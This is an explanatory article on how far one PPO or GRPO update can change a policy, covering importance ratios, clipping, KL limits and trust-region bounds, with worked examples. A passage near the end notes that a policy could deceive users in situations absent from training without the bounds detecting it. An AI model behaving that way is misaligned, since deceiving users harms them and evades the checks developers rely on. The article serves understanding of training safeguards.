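# How far one PPO update can change a policy: importance ratios, clipping and trust regions

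## What happens in one PPO update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers have since used PPO and its variants to train language models, first chatbots on human ratings and later reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check.

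Generating samples is slow, so PPO takes several training steps on each batch before discarding it. After every step, the model differs a little more from the one that produced the batch, so the samples become less representative of what the model would now do. PPO therefore tries to keep the new model close to the old one, which is why it is called "proximal".

### The order of events

The model under training acts as a policy: a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). One update runs in this order:

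1. The current policy generates a batch of samples. A language model writes answers to a set of prompts, and a reward model or a checking program scores them.
2. The training program computes an advantage for each sampled action: how much better the action did than expected. A positive advantage means that training should make the action likelier, a negative one that it should make the action less likely.
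3. The program stores the probability that the policy gave to each sampled action. These old probabilities stay frozen for the rest of the update.
4. The program divides the batch into minibatches and takes a gradient step (a single change of the model's parameters) on each, usually going through the whole batch more than once. A batch of 1,000 samples, in minibatches of 100, with three passes, gives thirty gradient steps.
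5. The program throws the batch away. The policy as it now stands becomes the proximal policy, the one from which the next update will measure change.

Here, "update" means the whole cycle, and "gradient step" means one of the changes made in the fourth stage. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert says that one to four gradient steps per batch is common. In standard PPO, the proximal policy is also the behaviour policy, which generated the samples, but in large asynchronous training systems the two differ.

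PPO estimates the expected reward in the definition of advantage with a second network, called the value function or critic. It trains this network to predict the reward still to come from each situation, then computes the advantage by comparing the outcome with that prediction.

### Two actions in numbers

Suppose a user's request is ambiguous and the policy can either answer at once, with probability 0.8, or ask a clarifying question, with probability 0.2. Asking earns a reward of 1 and answering earns 0. The expected reward is 0.2, so the advantage is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 for asking and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for answering. A few gradient steps then shift the probabilities to 0.7 for answering and 0.3 for asking. We can measure that change in several ways.

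The importance ratio is the probability of a sampled action under the current policy divided by its probability under the earlier one. When the probability of asking rises from 0.2 to 0.3, its ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The probability of answering falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so its ratio is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Both probabilities change by 0.1, but the ratio measures relative change, which is a 50% increase for asking and a 12.5% decrease for answering.

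Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0 (identical policies) to 1 (policies that never choose the same action). Here it is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, measured in nats. The divergence from the old policy to the new one is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.026 nats. Swapping the two policies changes the result to about 0.028. For comparison, Schulman and colleagues report a KL divergence of about 0.02 after the first PPO update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

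Entropy measures how evenly a single policy spreads its probability across actions. The old policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the new one 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equally likely actions. A policy that answers immediately 99% of the time is nearly deterministic, with an entropy of 0.06. Training raised entropy in this example because the rewarded action was the rare one. Rewarding the common action would have lowered it.

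### Why reused samples need a ratio

A batch of 100 samples drawn from the old policy in exact proportion contains 80 answers and 20 questions. Their advantages average zero, as expected under the policy that produced them. Under the new policy's probabilities, the average would be 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.10. The plain average of the batch differs because the batch has too many answers and too few questions to match the new policy. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each sample's advantage by its importance ratio. The weighted sum is 80 × 0.875 × (−0.2) + 20 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 10, and dividing by 100 gives the same 0.10.

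Averaged over the batch, the product of ratio and advantage is the unclipped surrogate objective:

$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[r_t A_t\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability under the current policy, $p_{\text{old}}$ the probability under the frozen policy, $a_t$ the sampled action, $s_t$ the situation and $A_t$ the advantage. This objective estimates, from old data, how much better the current policy would do. It is a surrogate because the ratio corrects the choice of action in each situation, but the situations still come from the old policy. This causes an error in an answer thousands of tokens long, though not in the one-step example. The trust-region theorems bound that error for policies that stay close together.

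Nothing in the formula keeps them close. In the example the objective goes on rising until the policy always asks, at a ratio of 5. An action that had a probability of 0.01 could reach a ratio of 100, so a single lucky sample could dominate the batch. The clipped objective takes away the gain from moving that far:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

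The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which is 0.8 to 1.2 with the usual ε = 0.2. A sampled question with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 0.8 has an unclipped term of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and a clipped term of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The objective uses the minimum, 0.96, which doesn't change if asking becomes even more likely, so the sample no longer contributes to the gradient. A sampled answer has a ratio of 0.875, which is inside the range, so clipping doesn't change its term. The batch average is 0.052, compared with 0.10 without clipping. Taking the minimum makes the estimate pessimistic, because it ignores improvements beyond the range but includes deteriorations.

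Schulman and colleagues compared the objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task and scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The unclipped objective averaged −0.39, which is negative because the policy ended far worse than random on one task. The clipped objective averaged 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at ε = 0.2 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. With so few runs, the differences among the three clip settings are weak evidence for choosing 0.2 in particular, but the evidence for having some limit is much stronger.

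At the first gradient step on a batch, the current policy is identical to the frozen one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The learning rate controls the size of that step. If a run takes only one gradient step per batch, and the old and current probabilities match at that step, clipping never has an effect.

### GRPO

When PPO trains a language model, the critic is usually another large language model, which takes up memory and is hard to train well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct,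 its advantage is +2.65. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Every token of an answer receives the same advantage, and the ratio and the clip work as in PPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert notes that some researchers remove the division for that reason. The division is part of the advantage calculation, so a GRPO run may favour certain behaviours even without clipping.

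### Three limits

PPO has three devices for keeping the new policy close to the old one, and a training run can use any of them without the others. Writers on PPO often describe them as if they were a single device.

Within one update, the clip applies to each sampled action separately, so the formula does not fully support Lambert's description of it as ensuring that the policy cannot change too drastically. In the example, sampled questions stop contributing once the probability of asking reaches 0.24, a ratio of 1.2. Sampled answers still have a ratio of 0.95 at that point, so they continue to lower the probability of answering and, because there are only two actions, raise the probability of asking. They stop contributing only when the probability of asking passes 0.36, a ratio of 1.8 for asking. Even then, the clip does not pull the policy back. It only stops the clipped samples from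 pushing the policy further, and other samples can still move it because they share the same parameters.

A limit on the KL divergence between successive policies applies to the whole distribution, including actions that were not sampled. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), maximises the unclipped objective while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, averaged over the sampled situations, below a constant δ. This constraint is the practical form of a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one for estimates made from its samples to remain reliable. Schulman and colleagues also tried a softer version that subtracts β times the KL divergence from the objective. After each update, β is doubled if the divergence exceeded 1.5 times a target and halved if it fell below the target divided by 1.5. Because β changes only after an update,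 a single update can overshoot the target. The best setting of this version averaged 0.74 on the robotics tasks, slightly below clipping.

A KL penalty towards a reference model compares the policy with a fixed earlier model, usually a copy from just before reinforcement learning began. Only this penalty addresses drift over the whole run, because its reference stays fixed. Suppose the probability of asking starts at 0.001 and each update multiplies it by exactly 1.2. After 35 updates, the policy asks more than half the time. Each update ended within the clip range and moved the policy by no more than about 0.02 nats, yet the final policy is about 3.4 nats from where it started. Runs often last for thousands of batches. A reference penalty would apply to the full 3.4 nats, but it too is not a hard limit, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

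The version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses both the clip and the reference penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on language models that call tools while solving math problems, keeps the clip but omits the penalty. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have switched the penalty off. Without the penalty, the only remaining limits on how far the policy can change reset with every batch.

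### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward in methods such as PPO is a signal that reshapes the computations behind a policy's action probabilities. In his words, it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He disputes the common expectation that a system trained by reinforcement will end up pursuing reward as its goal. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, training builds up the routines that recognise trash and carry it. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped to produce the rewarded behaviour.

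Turner and Quintin Pope built this idea into a wider account called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward centre. This strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. Many such events build up a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar contexts. Udell and Noosphere89's Alignment Forum entry on shard theory applies the same definition to artificial networks, where circuits that bring about reinforcement become more likely to activate again.

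Turner's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it needs two corrections for PPO. He made the first himself in November 2022, when he withdrew the claim as "not true in general" for policy-gradient methods and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A gradient step that raises the probability of a sampled action can build a new computation or weaken an opposing one, as well as strengthen the one that produced the action. Second, PPO responds to advantage, so a rewarded answer that did worse than expected becomes less likely. Turner also argues from examples, without measurements on trained networks, and says he is unsure whether his model is right.

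In his essay, he also conjectures that training changes a network most easily along concepts it already has, so an agent that runs from wolves and then meets a frightening bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. That would be a change of disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including ones absent from training. None of the three limits measures dispositions. They compare probabilities on the prompts and texts in the batch, and a KL limit usually averages over them. An average of 0.01 nats over a hundred situations can come from a shift of a full nat in one of them and none in the rest, and it doesn't measure changes on prompts outside the batch.

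Small updates therefore don't guarantee that PPO changes dispositions gradually. Many small updates could add up to a slow drift, or a tendency could stay rare for most of a run and then take over within a few dozen updates, as asking did in the example. The clip and its relatives may also favour some behaviours over others that earn the same reward. Because the clip limits the ratio of new to old probability, an action that starts at a probability of 0.01 leaves the clip range at 0.012, while one that starts at 0.8 can rise to 0.96 first. Lambert warns that the clip may keep a model from learning rare but important steps of reasoning.

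## What the trust-region theorems guarantee

The surrogate objective is computed on states sampled from the old policy, so it misestimates the performance of a new policy that visits different states. The trust-region theorems bound this error.

Adding a second step to the earlier example shows the surrogate's error. The policy first either asks or answers. If it asks, it then either uses or ignores the user's reply. It earns 1 if it asks and uses the reply, and 0 otherwise. The old policy asks with probability 0.2 and, after asking, uses the reply with probability 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.04. A new policy that raises both probabilities to 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.09, but the surrogate predicts 0.08 because it weights the improvement at the second step by the old policy's probability of reaching that step, 0.2, instead of the new policy's, 0.3. If asking and using the reply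 earned −1 instead, the surrogate would overestimate the new policy's expected reward by 0.01. Raising both probabilities to 0.4 instead of 0.3 doubles the change and quadruples the error to 0.04.

The error grows with the square of the policy change because it arises only when the new policy both reaches different states and acts differently from the old policy in them.

### Conservative policy iteration

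Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference between two policies. In the notation of later papers it is

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{new}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

Here η is the expected return, the total reward over an episode with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. The weight ρ(s) is how often a policy visits situation s, discounted the same way. The surrogate L is this formula with ρ_old in place of ρ_new, because there are no samples from the new policy yet.

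The usual method at the time was to estimate the value of every action and switch at once to the action that looked best in each situation. With imperfect estimates, such a switch can make the policy much worse. Kakade and Langford's alternative, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small fraction α of a candidate policy π′ into the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\pi'$$

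For each action, the new policy follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Kakade and Langford showed that its return is at least the surrogate L minus a penalty of 2εγα²/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest magnitude of the candidate's expected advantage in any situation. The surrogate's gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², so a small enough α improves the return if the candidate's expected advantage is positive on average over the situations the old policy visits.

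The α that guarantees improvement can be tiny. Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and the maximum reward R. For a candidate policy with an average advantage of 𝔸, they set α to (1 − γ)𝔸/4R, which guarantees that the scaled return rises by at least 𝔸²/8R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the new policy follows the candidate for an average of one action in 4,000, and its scaled return rises by at least 0.00125.

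### TRPO's theorem

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, because every update adds another policy to the mixture. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies. In their Theorem 1, α is the largest total variation between the old and the new policy in any situation:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

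This ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any situation. It is unrelated to PPO's clip range, which is also written ε.

The proof couples the two policies through shared random numbers so that, in the same state, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. They stay in the same state until they first disagree, so the surrogate correctly measures the effect of the first disagreement. The probability that they have disagreed by step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t, which is roughly tα when α is small. The new policy's expected advantage in any state is at most 2αε. Multiplying these two bounds gives an error proportional to α² at each step, and the discounted sum of these errors gives the penalty.

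Because the square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, Schulman and colleagues could restate the theorem as

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\, D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where the divergence is again the largest in any situation. Call the right-hand side M. An algorithm that chooses each new policy to maximise M can never lower the expected return, for the following reasons:

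1. At the old policy, M equals the true return. The divergence of a policy from itself is zero, and its own advantages average zero.
2. The maximum of M is at least as high as its value at the old policy, since the old policy is one of the candidates.
3. The true return of the chosen policy is at least M, by the theorem. It is therefore at least the old policy's return.

The second step works with any policy that scores higher on M than the old one, even if it doesn't maximize M. But the argument requires exact advantages and the divergence in every situation the policy could encounter.

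### The guarantee at practical step sizes

The robot experiments in the TRPO paper used γ = 0.99. The discounted weights of all steps then add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so if the largest advantage is 1, the surrogate can rise by at most 100. The penalty coefficient C is 4 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01, the limit that Schulman and colleagues used in practice, gives a penalty of 396. The theorem's lower bound on the change in return is therefore at most 100 − 396 = −296. By the exact formula, no policy change can lower the return by more than 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing further at this step size.

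Some of the penalty's size comes from loose algebra. Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound on total variation, the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.071 here. Using this bound in the line of the proof just before the final simplification gives a penalty of about 25 instead of 396. But a policy within that distance of the old one can raise the surrogate by at most 14, so even the smaller penalty is too large for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

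At γ = 0.99, the KL form can guarantee an improvement only if the divergence stays below about 0.000013 nats in every state. No action's probability could then move by more than about a quarter of a percentage point per update. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, because the possible gain and the penalty both scale with the largest advantage. Schulman and colleagues call the resulting steps "prohibitively small".

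### What practical TRPO changes

The algorithm that people actually run departs from the theorem in three places:

- A constraint on the KL divergence replaces the penalty. Schulman and colleagues set its limit δ to 0.01 in all their experiments. They found a penalty coefficient hard to choose robustly. In their comparison, a method with a fixed coefficient learned the two easier control tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward, while TRPO solved all four tasks.
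- The average KL divergence over visited situations replaces the maximum over all situations. Schulman and colleagues could compute the maximum only for cart-pole, a pole-balancing task with a six-parameter policy. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly there, with a broadly similar result. That is thin evidence for networks with thousands of parameters, let alone billions.
- Samples replace exact values. TRPO estimates advantages from the rewards that follow each sampled action, and the theorem makes no allowance for errors in those estimates.

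TRPO solves the constrained problem approximately. It treats the surrogate as linear, with gradient g, and the KL divergence as quadratic in the parameter change. The curvature of that quadratic is the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to small parameter changes. Under these approximations the best direction is the natural gradient, s = F⁻¹g, which accounts for how far the probabilities move and not just the parameters, as an ordinary gradient step does. TRPO multiplies s by √(2δ/sᵀFs) so that the quadratic estimate of the divergence equals δ. For a neural network F is too large to store, so TRPO computes s with about ten iterations of the conjugate gradient algorithm, which needs only products of F with a vector.

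Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of asking, controls the policy. If asking has probability 0.2, F is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the proposed step raises the probability to 0.263. The true KL divergence of that step is 0.0107, slightly over the limit of 0.01. If the probability starts at 0.01, the approximation is worse, and the step raises the probability to 0.040 with a divergence of 0.017. TRPO therefore ends each update with a line search, which measures the actual divergence and surrogate at the proposed point and shortens the step until the divergence is within the limit and the surrogate has improved. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, an occasional large step caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

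A KL limit can also let rare actions grow more than PPO's clip range does, and common actions less. With a limit of 0.01 nats in a given state, an action with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.031, whereas the clip range ends at 0.012. An action with probability 0.8 can rise only to about 0.85, whereas the clip range extends to 0.96. Any tendency of clipping to favour actions that are already common is therefore not a property of trust regions in general.

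### Bounds on average divergence

The theorem's maximum over all situations is impossible to measure in any large task. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced it with an average, by showing that the shift in visited situations is at most proportional to the average total variation between the policies. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used this to analyse the algorithm that people run. If an update maximises the surrogate within an average KL limit of δ, the return can fall by at most

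$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε′ is the size of the new policy's largest expected advantage in any situation. This is a real advance, since TRPO aims to control exactly this average. But at δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the worst case is a loss of about 1,400ε′, and the exact formula already limits the loss to 100ε′ with no trust region at all. To improve on that, δ would have to be below about 0.00005. And although the divergence is now an average, ε′ is still a maximum over situations that the samples may not include.

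The guarantees are pessimistic partly because of the algebra, but also because the theorems must cover tasks where a single wrong action changes everything after it. Two policies that disagree on one action in a hundred will disagree at least once in 63% of hundred-step episodes.

Achiam's earlier paper also accounts for errors in the estimated advantages, which TRPO's theorem leaves out. These errors increase the penalty, but at γ = 0.99 an error as large as ε′ increases it by only about 1%. Most of the penalty comes from the term for the change in which states the policy visits, so better advantage estimates would barely tighten the bound.

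### PPO with clipping

These results concern algorithms that limit a divergence, while standard PPO only clips the ratios in its objective. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL divergence could not exceed about 0.02 nats, but the two-action example showed that clipping doesn't keep the ratios in that range.

In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (October 2026), Su, Liu and colleagues analyze PPO as it usually runs, with the clip, a learned critic and several passes over each batch. They assume that the average KL divergence from the old policy to the current one stays within a budget κ at every gradient step, rather than deriving such a limit from the clip. Many PPO implementations stop an update early when the measured divergence gets too high, but Su and colleagues point out that measuring it on a minibatch doesn't establish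 the limit their proof needs.

Given the budget, they bound the share of clipped samples. The average distance of the ratio from 1, over the old policy's actions, is exactly twice the total variation. By Markov's inequality, the share of samples whose ratio is at least ε_clip away from 1 is at most that average divided by ε_clip. Pinsker's inequality then turns total variation into KL divergence:

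$$\text{share of clipped samples} \le \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}}{\epsilon_{\text{clip}}}$$

For κ = 0.01 and a clip range of 0.2, at most 71% of samples can fall outside it. This limit drops to 22% at κ = 0.001 and reaches 100% at κ = 0.02, about the divergence that the PPO paper reports after the first update on Hopper. The true share can be much lower. In the one-step example, where the probability of asking rises from 0.2 to 0.3, only the questions leave the clip range, and they make up 20% of the samples. A small divergence implies few clipped samples, but the converse is false, since the policy may have changed enormously in a few situations.

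Under the main theorem, the average squared size of the expected return's gradient falls towards a floor made up of several errors as training goes on. The clipping error adds a term proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε_clip)², which is 36κ for a clip range of 0.2 and 121κ for 0.1, so a narrower clip range weakens the guarantee at a fixed divergence budget. Su and colleagues caution that this describes their upper bound and may not describe the actual error. A second term, also proportional to κ, accounts for the policy's drift away from its samples and grows with the number of actions in an episode. For an answer of 1,000 tokens it is about 1,064κ, roughly thirty times the clipping term at a clip range of 0.2.

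A gradient near zero gives training little signal for changing the policy, which can happen at a poor policy as well as a good one. The proof also assumes that the probability of every relevant action never falls below a fixed minimum and that the critic can represent the true values exactly. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

Language-model training often uses no discounting (γ = 1), which makes TRPO's constant C infinite. Repeating the proof for an answer of T tokens gives a finite penalty of at most 2εα²T(T − 1), while the surrogate can gain at most 2εαT. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below 1/(T − 1). For a 1,000-token answer, the old and new policies would have to differ by about one token per answer or less.

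### What the guarantees leave out

The bounds protect only the expected return on the training task, even when they hold by a wide margin. Suppose one situation in 10,000 calls for a clarifying question, and an update cuts the probability of asking there from 99.9% to 0.1%. The divergence in that situation is 6.9 nats, but it adds only 0.0007 to the average divergence, which is 7% of TRPO's usual limit. If reward in that situation contributes little to the total, the expected return barely changes either.

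The original theorem, which uses a maximum over all situations, would have prevented this. At γ = 0.99, an algorithm that followed it exactly would need about 200 updates to raise any action's probability from near zero to one half, however rare the situation. This guarantees gradual change, at least within the training task. Practical TRPO lacks this guarantee because it replaces the maximum with an average.

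Learning can stall even when small gradient steps keep the expected return from falling. Kakade and Langford describe a task with two states in which a policy starts out spending 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second. They follow the gradient with infinitesimally small steps, so the return never falls. Yet as the policy learns to stay in the first state, its share of time in the second drops as low as one part in ten million, leaving it little chance to learn the better behaviour there. Progress then stalls on a very long plateau. They attribute this to expected return being "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", and propose starting training episodes from a wider spread of states.

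The formulas don't account for situations absent from training. Two policies that act identically in every training situation have the same return, the same surrogate and zero divergence from each other, even if one would deceive users in a setting that training never produced. *Constrained Policy Optimization* goes a little further than the other results by also bounding costs. If a developer assigns a cost to each unsafe action, for example, the bound limits how far an update can push the total cost past the permitted amount in the worst case. This bound has the same form as the one for lost reward, so it is just as loose at practical step sizes, and it covers only costs that someone defined in advance and measured during training.

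Each guarantee also covers only one update, so over many updates that all satisfy the theorem, the policy can move any distance from where it began, as long as the expected return never falls.

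## What clipping does to the gradient, worked by hand

Su and colleagues had to assume a limit on the KL divergence in their convergence proof because the clip doesn't provide one. The gradient of a single sample shows why.

Clipping can affect training only through the gradient of the objective, since that is what changes the parameters. For one sample with ratio r and advantage A, the unclipped term is rA. The gradient of a ratio is the ratio itself times the gradient of the log-probability, so the sample contributes

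$$g = m\, r A\, \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)$$

The factor m is 0 when the ratio is outside the clipping range and the minimum in the objective selects the clipped term, because that term is then constant and its gradient is zero. Otherwise m is 1.

### The six cases

The table uses ε = 0.2, advantages of +1 and −1, and one ratio from each region.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
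|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 (below) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | On: raises the probability, back towards its old value |
| +1 | 1.0 (inside) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | On: raises the probability |
| +1 | 1.5 (above) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | **Off** |
| −1 | 0.5 (below) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | **Off** |
| −1 | 1.0 (inside) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | On: lowers the probability |
| −1 | 1.5 (above) | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | On: lowers the probability, back towards its old value |

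Clipping zeroes a sample's gradient only when the sample's importance ratio r has already left the range [1 − ε, 1 + ε] in the direction that its advantage A favours. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a sample keeps its gradient if A(r − 1) ≤ 0 or |r − 1| ≤ ε.

The first and last rows show why the objective needs the minimum. In both, something other than the sample's own gradient has moved the action's probability in the wrong direction, and the sample's gradient pushes it back. Clipping without the minimum would set the gradient to zero in these two cases as well. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested that version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

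### The first gradient step

At the first gradient step of a standard PPO update, every ratio is 1, so every sample contributes to the gradient and clipping can't limit the size of that step.

A single parameter, the log-odds of asking, controls the policy that asks a clarifying question with probability 0.2. On the batch of 80 answers and 20 questions, the gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16. With plain gradient ascent and a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the probability of asking to 0.227, a ratio of 1.13, which is inside the clipping range. With a learning rate of 8, the first step raises it to 0.47. The ratio is then 2.4 for asking and 0.66 for answering, and the KL divergence is 0.16 nats. Clipping now sets the gradient to zero for all 100 samples, so further steps on the batch change nothing. But clipping doesn't reverse the first step, and the next update's ratios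 are computed relative to the new policy.

A single step can move a sample's ratio much further than ε from 1. Lambert describes the objective as pushing an update at most ε away, but ε only marks the point where the objective stops increasing for that sample. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that how far PPO moves depends heavily on the method that optimises the objective, and less on the objective itself.

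The size of the step depends on the optimizer as well as the learning rate. Schulman and colleagues recommend Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Each parameter then typically moves by about the learning rate or less, whether the gradients are large or small. Many implementations also shrink any gradient whose norm (its length across all parameters) exceeds a limit, which was 0.5 in the OpenAI code that Engstrom and colleagues studied. With plain gradient ascent, that limit would cap the step's length at half the learning rate. Adam largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradients, so with Adam the limit mainly reduces the effect of the occasional batch with an unusually large gradient.

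These settings all control distance in parameters. The same distance can barely change the policy in one situation and overturn it in another.

Derivations for runs with one gradient step per batch, such as the one in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), remove the minimum and the clip. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping can therefore be enabled in a run but never take effect. Finding ε = 0.2 in a configuration file isn't evidence that clipping influenced the result. Clipping can still take effect in such a run if the ratios already differ from 1 at the start, because the samples are stale or two programs compute the probabilities differently.

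### Small steps

When steps are small, clipping can have almost no effect, even in a run that reuses its batches. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated the average change GRPO makes to a policy in this case. They treat a language model as choosing among a few "reasoning modes", or recurring ways of solving a problem, and expand the expected change in powers of the step size η. The term proportional to η is the ordinary policy gradient. Importance ratios enter only in the η² term, because a step moves each ratio away from 1 by an amount proportional to η, and the resulting change in the gradient is then multiplied by η again. Halving η therefore halves the main effect and quarters the correction. Below some step size, no ratio reaches the edge of the clipping range, so clipping has no effect at all.

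This holds only for steps much smaller than the clip range, so it doesn't apply to a run in which many samples reach the edge of that range. But it does mean that some biases have a cause other than clipping. In the same model, training concentrates on whichever correct mode was most probable at the start, even without clipping.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) argues that clipping does not change the set of policies at which training can come to rest. If the expected unclipped gradient at a policy is zero, the first step leaves the policy unchanged, and so does every later step. If the gradient isn't zero, small enough steps always move the policy. Clipping can still change the path training takes and, if there are several resting points, perhaps which one the policy reaches.

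In the paper's simulations, training with one pass over each batch ended within 0.008 of the predicted resting point. Reusing batches raised the largest error to 0.025 with four gradient steps per batch and 0.074 with eight, while up to 2.9% of samples were outside the clipping range and contributed no gradient. Reusing a batch also fits its noise repeatedly, so the errors don't isolate the effect of clipping. The errors were small compared with the gap of 0.50 to 1.10 between the resting points of the two training rules compared.

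### Why a ratio can keep moving outside the range

When clipping sets a sample's gradient to zero, the gradient is zero whether the ratio is 1.21 or 12, so the sample does nothing to bring its ratio back toward 1 while the rest of the batch moves the parameters. A small step of size β along the gradient of the whole objective changes a sample's ratio by about β times the inner product of that gradient with the gradient of the ratio. Clipping removes the sample's own contribution to this inner product but leaves those of the other samples. Wang and colleagues proved that if the inner product has the same sign as the sample's advantage, a small enough step moves the ratio further outside the clipping range. They checked this condition on more than a million samples from simulated control tasks and found that it held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

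When prompts share parameters, the gradient from one sample can push another sample's ratio past the clipping limit. Suppose the limit is 1.2 and one parameter adds equally to the log-odds of asking a question on two prompts. The policy asks with probability 0.2 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and the batch contains one sampled question from each, both with a positive advantage. As the parameter rises, clipping removes the first sample's gradient when its probability reaches 0.24. The second sample keeps raising the parameter until its own probability reaches 0.6. By then the first sample's probability is 0.27, a ratio of 1.36. Clipping would never remove the gradient of a question from a third prompt where the policy already asks with probability 0.9, because its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

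Momentum can move a ratio even when clipping has set every sample's gradient to zero, because optimizers with momentum, including Adam, step along an average of recent gradients. In the example with a learning rate of 8, adding ordinary momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 makes the second step 90% as long as the first, although the new gradient is zero. That step raises the probability of asking from 0.47 to 0.74.

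The objective may also contain terms that clipping doesn't affect. Schulman and colleagues add an entropy bonus in some versions and, when the policy and the critic share parameters, a term for the critic's error. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) notes that a KL penalty towards a reference model also still acts on clipped tokens. This penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, which may be far from the policy that began the update.

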